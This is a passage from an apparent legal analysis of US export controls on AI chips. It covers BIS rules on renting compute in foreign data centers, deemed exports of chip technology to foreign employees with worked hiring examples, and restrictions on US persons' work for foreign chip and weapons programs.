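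| 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 7.9 million | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 67% | 15.8 million | Applies | Applies |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | Does not apply | Applies |

BIS's usual policy for companies outside China that are headquartered in a D:5 country is to presume denial, but it reviews license applications under § 744.24 case by case. If BIS applies both policies as written, a Chinese company could have a better chance of renting 1,000 chips in a large data center than 150 in a small one.

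BIS's call for voluntary self-disclosures could therefore apply to a server company that shipped to a Malaysian data center in 2024, knowing that a Chinese customer had reserved most of it.

### The fair-notice objection

Many exporters read the 2023 control differently. National Law Review mocked the idea that renting computing power to China had been illegal since 2023 without the companies realizing it. Legal 500 states that US export controls didn't bar data centers from providing this kind of remote access before the new rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney is more cautious and writes that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" it.

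American law gives this complaint some support. The Constitution's guarantee of due process bars an agency from punishing people under a rule that didn't give them fair warning of what it prohibited. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court also said that judges shouldn't defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if that reading would create unfair surprise.

The record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) helps the exporters. When BIS adopted the control in October 2023, it asked for public comments on rented cloud capacity and said it was still considering how to respond to China's use of it. It would have had little reason to ask if it had just prohibited the largest rentals. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* summarizes BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 as concerning exports *to* companies headquartered in D:5 countries and discussing where the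 company receiving the items was located. BIS also knew how to regulate remote use explicitly, since its January 2026 policy on the H200 required Chinese buyers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

BIS can reasonably answer, based on the text, that "for" is broader than "to." If a Chinese company signs a contract for an entire data center before the operator orders any chips, it is natural to say that the seller is exporting the chips for that company. The 2009 opinion doesn't contradict this, because it dealt with whether selling computing capacity is itself an export, while the 2023 control deals with the earlier shipment of the chips.

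That argument works well for a data center built for one Chinese customer, but less well for an ordinary cloud provider where a Chinese company happened to use 51% of the capacity. The phrase "for an entity" contains no percentage, and an exporter in 2024 had no obvious way to know that BIS would set the threshold at half.

Reporting an old shipment in response to the call for self-disclosures can reduce a company's penalty, but it also gives BIS the facts for a case the company might have won. A company has less to report if it never knew who the data center's main customer would be, since § 744.23 also depends on the seller's knowledge.

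### Does BIS have the authority?

Even with perfect notice, BIS can regulate only what Congress has authorized. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, as well as certain activities of US persons. A Malaysian company that rents computing time to a Chinese company isn't a US person, and under BIS's older reasoning it sends no item to its customer. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to expand BIS's authority by regulating that service.

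Congress has considered giving BIS this power explicitly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR, including through the cloud. The House has passed the bill, but it hasn't become law. Because BIS had supported the bill, critics can fairly question whether the agency already had this power.

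Still, that evidence is weaker than it looks. Agencies often support bills that would remove doubt about a power they already have, and courts are reluctant to draw conclusions from a bill that Congress failed to pass. It is more useful to examine what each part of § 744.24 regulates.

BIS has clear authority to require a license for shipping new chips to a data center with a known restricted use, because the shipment is an export or reexport and BIS has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with them. Its authority is more debatable when an operator changes customers, because BIS must then treat a change in use as a transfer even though nothing moves. Its authority is weakest when it demands that existing services get a license within 90 days, at least where the operator is not shipping or changing anything.

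Agencies also seem to have disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS's announcement said that it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, unusual wording that WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement.

A court may not settle the question soon. Companies normally challenge regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted BIS's work under the 2018 Act from most of that law, so the issue is more likely to come up when BIS tries to penalize someone. Judges would then interpret the statute themselves. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), they no longer defer to an agency's reading just because it is reasonable.

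### Data centers in the United States

The same Beijing developer could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license under § 744.24. The section applies to exports, reexports and transfers, and National Law Review explains that chips installed in an American data center have not been exported. Putting them to a new use isn't a transfer either, because BIS defines a transfer as a change within a foreign country. BIS's instructions on customer checks also refer to the "foreign data center."

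It looks odd to restrict 758 chips in Malaysia but not 10,000 in Virginia, since a Chinese developer can train the same model in either place. American officials can more easily inspect a data center in the United States and demand its records, and its chips are less likely to be diverted abroad, but these advantages mostly help against smuggling.

Other rules still apply to American cloud companies, including sanctions and the limits on US persons' support for certain weapons and military-intelligence work. In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed using emergency economic powers to make these companies verify foreign customers' identities and report some large AI training runs. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving BIS power over remote access to items subject to the EAR. Because everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, BIS could then require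 licenses for renting out chips in Virginia as well as Malaysia.

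## When does sharing technology with a foreign employee count as an export?

An American company that explains certain chip technology to a Chinese engineer in Virginia may be exporting it to China, even if the engineer never leaves the state. This is called a deemed export. The company needs a license if it would need one to send the same information to the engineer's country and no License Exception applies. By contrast, a Beijing company can rent chips in Virginia without anyone making an export.

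According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, last updated before 2013, the rule exists because the agency considers working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor the most effective way to pass on sensitive know-how.

The basic provisions are in §§ 734.13 to 734.20, described below using BIS's August 2026 text. The Remote Access Rule amended Part 734 in November, but BIS's summary of that rule doesn't mention deemed exports, and the change to Part 734 that Holland & Knight describes concerns foreign-made AI model weights. Some special rules also apply to AI-chip technology.

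### Technology and source code

The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or for related work such as installing or repairing it. According to DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's export-control office, the information can be in any form, including a conversation, a photograph, a formula or a computer-aided design file. The files that describe a chip's layout are therefore technology, though the chip itself is not.

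A program's source code is the version people write and read, and its object code is the version a computer runs. Showing a foreign employee controlled source code is a deemed export, but letting them run the finished program is not, because the definition leaves out object code. That makes sense if the aim is to control know-how, since it is much harder to learn how a program works from its object code.

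### What counts as a release

A company exports technology to an employee only by "releasing" or otherwise transferring it. A release can happen through a spoken or written exchange, or when a foreign person's inspection of something reveals technology or source code.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined a release more broadly than the current rule, including foreign nationals' visual inspection of American equipment and facilities. BIS (2016) revised this and several other definitions. Now a visitor on a factory tour who walks past a closed machine receives no technology, but one who studies a screen showing its process settings might.

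The answer is less clear when a foreign employee has permission to open a folder of controlled files but never does. Under the regulation's wording, there is no release because nobody has inspected or exchanged anything. But the company would need good access records to prove that, so it has an obvious reason to lock the folder instead.

If a company needs a license to give someone a design file, it also needs one to give them the file's password or decryption key, provided it knows that doing so will result in an unauthorized release of the technology. A person who uses a password or key to obtain the technology for themselves needs the same authorization.

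Encrypted files get easier treatment. A company can send or store unclassified technology abroad without making an export if it meets BIS's conditions:

- The encryption is end-to-end, so the files are unreadable all the way from the sender to the intended recipient.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody else receives the means of decryption.
- The company doesn't intentionally store the files in a Country Group D:5 country.

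A foreign technician who maintains the server can then have access to the scrambled files without receiving any technology.

### Operating a controlled machine

Suppose a Chinese graduate student in Texas learns to run an etching machine that the university would need a license to ship to China. Depending on what the student learns, the university may be exporting technology even though the machine stays in Texas.

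Many control-list entries cover technology for the "use" of an item. The EAR define "use" narrowly as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, and information has to cover all six activities to be "use" technology. HEECA's *Using EAR controlled equipment* (2022), a guidance note from an association of British university export-control staff, concludes that merely operating equipment, or training someone to operate it, isn't "use." It adds that academics rarely do all six.

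Operating instructions usually fall outside the controls for a second reason. According to an archived BIS page, *Deemed Exports FAQs*, "required" technology means only the portion peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled performance. A guide to loading wafers and starting the machine would not help a student copy or improve it.

Some entries control a single activity, such as operation or repair, so the university still has to read the entry. HEECA says most of these entries cover space and military items. The student could also receive development or production technology in the same room, for example by reading the manufacturer's design drawings.

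### Whose nationality counts

A deemed export is treated as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of where the person was born or last arrived from.

According to BIS's FAQs, releasing technology in the United States to an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of Britain is an export to Britain. The same is true if the person becomes a British citizen, even if they keep their Indian citizenship. The table applies this rule to people working in the United States.

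| Employee | Country of the deemed export |
|---|---|
| Indian citizen on a US work visa | India |
| Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain | Britain |
| Chinese citizen who later became a Canadian citizen | Canada |
| Canadian citizen who later became a permanent resident of China | China |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None |
| Chinese citizen with asylum in the United States | None |

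The people in the last two rows are exempt because permanent residents and protected individuals aren't foreign persons. Applying for a green card isn't enough to qualify, which can matter a great deal to Indian and Chinese engineers, who often wait years to receive one.

The person's employer can matter too. In its FAQs, BIS gives the example of an Indian national on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List who joins an American firm's training program. The firm needs a license even for technology it could normally send to India without one, because BIS treats the release as going to the listed organization. If the person has permanently left that organization, only the ordinary rule for India applies.

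### The dispute over country of birth

Before 1994, sharing technical data inside the United States generally counted as an export only if the person sharing it knew or intended that the data would leave the country. The Commerce Department dropped that condition for releases to foreign nationals in 1994, which gave the rule its present form. In 2018, Congress included such releases in the Export Control Reform Act's definition of an export.

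In 2004, the Commerce Department's inspector general criticized the deemed-export rule for considering only a person's latest citizenship. Someone born in Iran could become a Canadian citizen and then receive technology that an American company couldn't share with an Iranian citizen. The inspector general recommended considering country of birth as well. He also recommended changing the "and" in the definition of "use" to "or," so that operating instructions alone would meet the definition.

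BIS asked for comments on both ideas in 2005. Universities and companies objected strongly, and BIS withdrew the ideas in 2006. In 2007, an advisory committee recommended looking more broadly at a person's ties, including where they were born and had lived. BIS kept the simpler test and wrote "most recent" citizenship or permanent residency into the regulation in 2016.

The State Department is stricter about weapons technology. Its ITAR rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 22. Foreign Relations § 22.120.17 Export*, treats a release as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. The Chinese-born Canadian in the table would count as both Chinese and Canadian.

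The case for the stricter test is that a foreign government can put pressure on relatives who stayed behind, even after a person becomes a citizen elsewhere. That's a real concern, but birthplace is a crude way to address it. It would cover someone who left China as a baby and miss a Canadian-born engineer with a business in Shanghai. A person can change the result of the BIS test by acquiring residency in another country, but the test is at least easy for an employer to apply.

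BIS requires license applications to list the foreign employee's place of birth and every foreign citizenship, so this information can affect whether BIS approves a license, though it doesn't affect whether the company needs one.

### Releases outside the United States

The same principle applies abroad. Suppose a Dutch company has a license to receive controlled American technology. If it shows the technology to a Chinese engineer it employs in Eindhoven, that is a deemed reexport to China, but showing it to a Dutch colleague is not.

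Section 734.20 exempts many of these releases. The Dutch company needs no further authorization if it knows the technology could be sent to the employee's country without a license or under a License Exception. It can also share the technology with regular employees whose only nationalities are in Country Group A:5, a group of close US partners, if the release takes place in one of those countries or the United States.

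The company has to do more if the engineer is Chinese. He must be a permanent and regular employee, which normally means employment for at least a year, and the company must have effective procedures against diversion. The company must also meet one of several further conditions. For example, the engineer might have a security clearance from the Dutch government, or the company might screen him for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries and have him sign a nondisclosure agreement.

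Substantive contacts with those countries include regular travel, a home, business relationships, and a salary there. BIS says nationality alone doesn't bar access, but it presumes that someone with such contacts poses a risk of diversion. An engineer who flies to Shanghai every New Year to see his parents could fail this test.

An employer in Texas that wants to show the same technology to the same engineer can't screen him instead of getting a license. In the Dutch case, BIS can keep some control by attaching conditions when it licenses the original export to the company, but it can't do this if the technology can go to the Netherlands without a license.

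### Published information and fundamental research

Most university researchers never need a deemed-export license because the EAR exclude published information and fundamental research. The EAR also exclude what universities teach in catalog courses and in the associated teaching laboratories.

Information counts as published once it is available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. A paper in a library, a talk at an open conference and code on a public website all qualify. A researcher can also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author or journal editor, as long as the researcher intends to make it public if the journal accepts it. Some encryption software stays subject to the EAR even after publication.

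Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The fundamental research exclusion covers technology and software that arise from it and that the researchers intend to publish, so they can discuss results with a foreign student before the paper comes out.

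The definition of fundamental research isn't limited to universities, so a company's research can qualify. But companies keep much of their work secret, and the exclusion stops applying to any work they decide to keep secret. If an AI company publishes a paper about a new training method but keeps the source code private, the exclusion covers only the paper. Whether the company needs a license to show the code to a foreign employee depends on the code's export classification.

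Contracts with sponsors cause many of the difficult cases. Researchers keep the exclusion if a sponsor only reviews a paper before publication to avoid accidentally revealing the sponsor's confidential information, or delays publication temporarily to protect patent rights. If the sponsor can veto publication for other reasons, the researchers aren't free to publish and lose the exclusion. They can regain it if the restrictions expire or the sponsor removes them.

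If a chipmaker pays a university to study ways of cooling processors, the results can be fundamental research. The exclusion for such research doesn't cover confidential design files that the chipmaker lends the laboratory, because it applies only to what the research produces. The laboratory may need a license to show the files to a Chinese doctoral student, even though she can freely read everything her own group discovers.

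Government funding can raise the same problem if the agency requires approval before publication or bars foreign citizens from the project. The results then qualify only once the researchers have satisfied all such controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in the contract to obey export law does not prevent the results from qualifying.

### What goes into an application

The Indian engineer in the earlier example is in California on a work visa. Her employer wants to share technology with her that needs a license for export to India, and no license exception applies.

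The employer submits the application to BIS online. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one foreign person per application. The employer must attach that person's passport, visa and work authorization. The form also requires a dollar value for the technology, and BIS accepts $1.

The main document is the letter of explanation. In it, the employer gives the ECCN of the technology, the address where the engineer will receive it and the form it will take, such as drawings or conversations. The letter also describes her job precisely and states what the company expects to gain from her work. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is not a sufficient description of the use.

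The foreign employee's résumé is more detailed than one she would send to an employer. It lists her degrees, jobs, research, publications and any military service, including her rank and duties. The company has to explain any gaps. BIS uses this history to judge the risk that the technology will reach someone else.

In the **technology control plan**, the employer explains how it will keep foreign employees from getting technology they aren't authorized to see. According to the older FAQs, BIS looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. For the engineer in California, this could mean a badge that opens only some laboratories and an account that can't open folders for other projects.

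BIS's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the license conditions. It also considers its licensing policy for the technology itself, so it can refuse a license even for a trustworthy employee. The superseded *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals* said more explicitly that BIS would approve an application only if its policy allowed approval for the employee's home country.

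A license can also cover only part of the technology the employer wants to share. In those older guidelines, the standard conditions for some chip technology excluded anything more advanced than the 65-nanometer generation and barred access to technology for making lithography machines.

Under the current standard license conditions, the engineer certifies in writing that she understands the terms, and the employer reports to BIS each year on her immigration and employment status. The license lasts only while her visa and work authorization are valid. If she gets a green card, the employer no longer needs the license, and BIS no longer requires the reports.

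For certain technologies, companies can avoid applying for individual licenses. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes a general license that BIS created in September 2024. It covers some deemed exports and reexports and requires annual reports.

### How long it takes

BIS's guidelines give no typical processing time for these applications. The general 90-day limit applies, but it excludes time BIS spends waiting for missing information from the applicant. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at the agency had stalled thousands of export license applications of all kinds, so employers can't rely on the formal deadline.

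In fiscal year 2001, the Commerce Department approved 822 deemed-export applications, about 72% of them for Chinese nationals, according to what is now the Government Accountability Office. That was few compared with the hundreds of thousands of foreigners who worked in American technology jobs at the time. The total excludes any employers that needed a license but didn't apply.

### The certification on Form I-129

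Many employers first encounter the rule when they sponsor a foreign worker's visa. On Form I-129, the petition for several kinds of temporary worker, the employer has to address export controls. As Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, explains, an employer filing for an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled professionals, must certify one of two things:

- It doesn't need a license to release its controlled technology to the worker.
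- It needs a license and will obtain one before giving the worker access.

The employer therefore has to classify the technology involved in the job before it files the petition, often months before the worker starts. If it ticks the first box without checking, it may be giving the government a false statement signed under penalty of perjury.

The certification applies to only some visa categories, including H-1B, L-1 for transfers within a company, and O-1A for people of extraordinary ability in fields such as science. The deemed-export rule is not limited to these categories, so an employer may also need a license to share controlled technology with a foreign graduate working on a student visa, even though it does not file an I-129 for them.

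The certification doesn't require the employer to have the license before the worker arrives. The engineer can start work on unrestricted projects while BIS considers the application.

### Hiring and citizenship discrimination

An employer needs to know a worker's nationality to follow the deemed-export rule, but it can break the law by asking in the wrong way or by acting on the answer.

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with at least four workers from rejecting US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. (Permanent residents can lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.) The EAR exempt all of these people from the deemed-export rule, and refer to the same statute to define protected individuals. A company therefore can't use the deemed-export rule to justify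 hiring only US citizens, because it doesn't need a deemed-export license for a refugee or a permanent resident either.

In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay a civil penalty of $365,000 in a settlement. The Justice Department had found that the company combined its export-control checks with its process for verifying that new employees may work in the United States. As a result, it required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. Neither check required one, because a green card proves both that its holder may work and that the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to them.

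The Justice Department made a broader accusation in August 2023, when it sued SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and refusing to hire them. The company allegedly did this on the mistaken ground that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. SpaceX denied discriminating. The department dropped the case in February 2025, before any judge had ruled on whether the accusation was true.

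The ban on citizenship-status discrimination generally doesn't protect people on work visas, so a company that declines to hire one of them because it would need a license probably doesn't violate that ban. It can still violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans national-origin discrimination. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII doesn't forbid discrimination based on citizenship alone, but said that employers can't use citizenship as a cover for discrimination based on national origin. A company that rejects Chinese citizens but hires other foreigners who would also need a license would have to explain why it treated them differently.

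BIS says the EAR don't regulate hiring. A company may employ anyone with permission to work, and an export license governs only the technology the company shares with them afterward.

To get the information it needs, a company can ask every new employee whether they are a US citizen, permanent resident, refugee or person granted asylum, without asking which. Only those who answer no then have to give their citizenships and foreign residencies. The company should keep these questions separate from its check that employees are authorized to work, which General Motors failed to do.

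## Which AI-chip jobs need a deemed-export license?

An American company needs a license to email an H100's design files to an engineer in Shanghai, and BIS would probably refuse. If the same engineer works in the company's California office, the company can usually show him the files without a license.

This is because of a one-sentence exclusion in § 742.6(a)(6)(iv). According to eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* (text as of June 8, 2026), the special license requirements for advanced computing items "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports." The exclusion covers the technology and source code for developing and producing the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090 and the ".z" products, as well as technology for high-bandwidth memory and for many chipmaking machines.

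The Remote Access Rule probably left the exclusion in place. Removing it would have affected much of the chip industry's workforce, yet BIS didn't list that among the rule's main changes. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) places the new requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii), one of the paragraphs the exclusion covers. If the exclusion's wording hasn't changed since June, a company doesn't need a license under the new requirement to share AI-chip technology with a Malaysian engineer in Texas. An employer would need to check the current text before relying on this.

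The end-use controls are unlikely to affect an ordinary design job. According to Holland & Knight, § 744.23(a)(3) restricts hardware "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, so an engineer's nationality alone would not trigger it. Other parts of § 744.23 restrict items for supercomputers and advanced chip plants in China. Those could apply if the employer knew that the engineer planned to take the technology to such a facility.

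Section 744.24 covers technology as well as hardware, but only when the exporter knows of a restricted use in a foreign data center. A harder case would be an engineer on loan from a Chinese cloud company who learns how to build servers for its data center in Malaysia.

### The case for the exclusion and the case against it

In a similar decision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) let existing foreign employees keep working with a newer type of transistor. It wrote that American chip companies have trouble hiring and keeping foreign experts, and that it wanted to avoid undercutting US leadership. It added that because chip technology is generally proprietary, companies already have strong reasons to vet employees, limit their access and make them sign nondisclosure agreements.

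BIS was even more worried about how license requirements would affect quantum computing. It noted that more than half of quantum-related degrees in the United States go to temporary residents, and wrote that requiring licenses for Chinese and other restricted nationals would be "devastating" to progress. It instead gave them a general license, which needs no individual application. In return, employers must send BIS annual reports on these employees and notify it within 30 days when one leaves.

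The main argument for ending the AI-chip exclusion is that it's inconsistent. BIS considers working side by side the most effective way to pass on know-how, yet it restricts emailing a file abroad while exempting the release of the same technology to a foreign colleague in a US office. A company's incentives also differ from the government's, because the company loses money if an engineer takes its designs to a competitor but doesn't bear the military consequences that BIS is trying to prevent.

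A recent criminal case gives some support to both sides. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. Google's own precautions didn't stop him from copying the files. But a license review might not have stopped him either. Google hired him in 2019 and the conduct in the case began in 2022, so reviewers would have had little to find when he was hired.

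Ending the exclusion would also affect many people who aren't Chinese, because companies could need licenses for engineers from any country with a destination-based requirement, such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and, since November, Brazil and Singapore. The exemption for US-headquartered recipients might help with Brazil and Singapore. In October 2023, BIS asked for views, due by December 18, on applying the chip controls to deemed exports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The exclusion was still in place in June 2026.

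Reporting seems a better first step than individual licenses. Under the exclusion, employers don't have to tell BIS which foreign nationals work with AI-chip designs, so the agency has little basis for judging how large the risk is. The quantum license gives BIS that information without making anyone wait for approval, and BIS can require a license for a particular person if something looks wrong.

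### Gate-all-around transistors

A transistor is a tiny switch, and its gate is the part that turns the current on and off. The H100 and B200 use transistors called FinFETs, in which the gate covers three sides of a raised strip of silicon. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the silicon on all sides, which reduces leakage and lets manufacturers make smaller transistors.

On September 6, 2024, BIS put technology for developing or producing gate-all-around chips in a separate entry, 3E905. The AI-chip exclusion doesn't cover this entry, which has its own national security and regional stability license requirements. Those requirements apply to some employees.

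| Employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Employed by September 6, 2024 | Hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Outside Country Groups D:1 and D:5, such as India or Taiwan | No license needed | No license needed |
| In D:1 or D:5, such as China, Vietnam or Iran | General license, with annual reports | Individual license needed |

The general license, in General Order No. 6, covers future versions of the same technology, so an engineer keeps access when the company moves to its next process. It covers contractors as well as employees, but not anyone BIS has restricted by name, for example on the Entity List.

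BIS reviews, under a presumption of denial, applications to export 3E905 technology to D:1 and D:5 countries. A company that hires a Chinese engineer today is therefore much worse off than one that hired her for the same work in August 2024.

It's less clear whether the general license still covers an engineer who changes jobs. It applies to people "already employed by entities" on the cutoff date, which could include someone who was working for a different chip company at the time. But BIS said it wanted to let employees *continue* their access, so the safer reading is that the permission applies only while they stay with the same employer. That gives Chinese engineers a strong reason not to change jobs and their employers an advantage in pay negotiations.

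The same rule sets different terms for other chipmaking technology. Employers also need a license to share technology for the masks used in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which print a chip's finest patterns, with D:1 and D:5 nationals. Those already employed on September 6, 2024 are exempt, and their employers don't have to file reports. Employers need no license under these controls to share technology for certain etching machines with employees, whatever their nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) introduced that exclusion.

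As the industry moves to gate-all-around transistors, 3E905's license requirement will reach more of the people who design AI chips, even if BIS changes no rules. For its MI450 series, for example, AMD chose TSMC's 2-nanometer process, which is TSMC's first with these transistors.

### A Chinese engineer designing a GPU

Suppose a company in California hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa to help design a data-center GPU that uses FinFETs. The GPU will fall under 3A090.a. Under § 742.6(a)(6)(iv), the AI-chip controls don't require the company to get a license.

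The company still has to check whether BIS controls any of the technology for another reason. ECCN 3E002, for example, covers technology for some processor cores that perform many calculations at once. BIS controls that technology for national security reasons, and the AI-chip exclusion doesn't remove that requirement. Parts of a GPU can resemble the cores in 3E002, but 3E002 excludes anything already in 3E001, where BIS puts technology for 3A090 chips. The company therefore has to classify the particular files and know-how the engineer will receive and can't rely on the finished chip's classification.

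National security controls don't always apply to employees either. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* notes that the national-security requirement for certain chipmaking-equipment entries excludes deemed exports, so an employer has to check each reason for control for an exclusion.

The exclusion also applies only within the United States. If the engineer opens the GPU's design files on his laptop while visiting his parents in Shanghai, that is an ordinary export to China and needs a license.

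If the company then moves him to work on a GPU with gate-all-around transistors, the license requirement comes from 3E905, through §§ 742.4(a)(5) and 742.6(a)(10). Since he joined after September 6, 2024, the company needs an individual license and will probably not get one. If he had become a Canadian citizen before taking the job, the company wouldn't need a license under 3E905.

The company may be able to keep him on part of the project. 3E905 covers only technology "required" for developing or producing gate-all-around chips, so it leaves out know-how that isn't specific to them. The foundry's recipe for making the transistors is clearly covered. A plan for dividing an AI model's calculations among the GPU's processing units probably isn't, because the plan would be much the same for a chip built with FinFETs. Detailed circuit layouts are harder to classify, since engineers adapt them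 to the transistors.

To separate the work, the employer would have to restrict conversations as well as files. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, lists webinars, phone calls, training sessions and facility tours among the ways a company can disclose controlled technology. So the engineer would have to leave the room when his colleagues discussed the manufacturing process.

### An Iranian engineer writing firmware

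Suppose an Iranian citizen on a work visa writes firmware for the FinFET GPU, the built-in software that starts the chip and manages its basic functions.

The company needs a license to show the Iranian engineer controlled documents about the GPU's design, even though it could show them to his Chinese colleague without one. The AI-chip exclusion removes only the special requirements in § 742.6. The separate restrictions on Iran, in § 746.7, still apply, and they cover anything on the control list that BIS controls for antiterrorism reasons, including the technology in 3E001.

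Whether the company needs a license to show him the firmware's source code depends on the code's classification. If the code is EAR99, the company can generally share it with him. If it is on the Commerce Control List and BIS controls it for antiterrorism reasons, the company needs a license. He doesn't receive an export by writing new code himself, but he can hardly do the job without reading existing code and the chip's documentation.

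Encryption can also affect whether a job needs a license. Firmware often includes encryption code that prevents the chip from running altered software. License Exception ENC lets American companies share encryption source code with most foreign employees who are developing products for them, including Chinese nationals but not Iranians. The employer must also check the Treasury Department's separate sanctions on Iran.

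### A Chinese engineer training models on H100s

An AI company in California employs a Chinese citizen to train language models on its H100s. The engineer starts training runs, monitors them and changes the settings. The company doesn't need a deemed-export license for this under the definition of an export in § 734.13, because the chips stay in the United States and running programs on them doesn't release the technology for making them.

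Section 744.24 doesn't apply either, however many H100s the company has, because the data center is in California.

The engineer also sees the company's training code and the model's weights. BIS no longer has an entry for model weights, and even the rescinded one exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in a favored group of countries. Ordinary training code is usually EAR99 or already public. The company should be more careful with chip-design software or a supplier's confidential chip documentation, because BIS may control those separately.

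If the engineer logs in from Shanghai to start a training run, BIS's older advice on remote use of software (summarized by the law firm Wiley) still helps the company as long as the engineer receives no code or controlled technology. But an AI engineer would often need to see code, and sending it to China is an actual export that the company has to classify. Friling Law's *When Digital Access Becomes An Export* (2026) warns that displaying code through a remote desktop can require the same analysis as sending the file.

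### A foreign student in open research

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student at an American university designs an experimental AI chip. Her group intends to publish its results and has accepted no restrictions on doing so. Under section 734.8, on fundamental research, those results aren't subject to the EAR, so the group can share them with her before publication, including results about gate-all-around transistors.

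To have the chip made, the group will probably need a foundry's design kit, a set of files that describe the foundry's transistors and its rules for laying out circuits. Foundries usually supply these kits under a confidentiality agreement. The research exclusion doesn't cover the kit, because the group didn't produce it and can't publish it.

If the kit is for a FinFET process, the AI-chip exclusion may let her use it without a license, once the university has checked for other controls. A kit for a gate-all-around process may contain 3E905 technology. The university would then need an individual license, unless she already worked there on September 6, 2024 and qualifies for the general license. Being enrolled as a student by that date might not be enough, because BIS wrote the general license for employees and contractors.

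The answer can change if she is visiting from a Chinese university on the Entity List, such as Beihang University, and will return there. BIS would probably treat showing her the kit as releasing it to Beihang, as it does for someone on sabbatical from a listed organization. The AI-chip exclusion wouldn't remove the license requirement created by Beihang's listing. She could still read the group's own results, since the EAR don't apply to them.

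## What work may a US person do for a foreign company?

Suppose a Japanese company makes an etching machine that isn't subject to the EAR and sells it to a chip plant in Shanghai. A Japanese engineer can repair the machine there without a BIS license, but an American engineer may need one, because § 744.6 restricts what US persons do even when no American product is involved.

Section 744.6(b) bars US persons from supporting weapons of mass destruction or certain military-intelligence bodies without a license. Paragraph (c)(2), which BIS added in October 2022, restricts a few kinds of work involving advanced chip plants and chipmaking equipment in Macau and the D:5 countries. The account below follows eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, which reproduces the text as of August 13, 2026. The summaries of the Remote Access Rule by National Law Review and A&O Shearman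 mention no change to § 744.6, but anyone relying on that section should check the current text.

The limits also apply to foreigners while they are in the United States, so a Chinese executive at a trade fair in San Francisco could need a license to approve a delivery over the phone.

### Weapons programs and military intelligence

Under paragraph (b), a US person needs a BIS license to support any of the following:

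- nuclear explosive devices, except in a list of exempt countries
- missiles, in Country Groups D:4 and E:2
- chemical or biological weapons, anywhere in the world
- whole plants for making certain chemical-weapon ingredients, outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on such chemicals
- military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in Groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba

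BIS defines a military-intelligence user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The definition excludes ordinary army units and civilian spy agencies, such as China's Ministry of State Security.

"Support" is much broader. It includes shipping a foreign item that isn't subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within one, if the person knows it is for one of these uses. It also includes facilitating such a shipment or transfer, and performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the project. BIS's examples include financing, storing, transporting and negotiating, so accountants as well as engineers at a Chinese missile factory could need a license.

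For the restriction to apply, the person needs to know only that the work *may* help, and the EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. An engineer who is sure her employer supplies a missile program can't defend herself by saying she doubted her own work would help.

Section 744.6 doesn't apply where another agency already controls the same work. For example, an American who helps a foreign army design a missile usually needs the State Department's permission under the ITAR, and wouldn't need a BIS license as well. When BIS has jurisdiction, it denies applications for work that would materially contribute to the weapons projects, and it presumes that it will deny applications for military intelligence work.

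### Advanced chip plants

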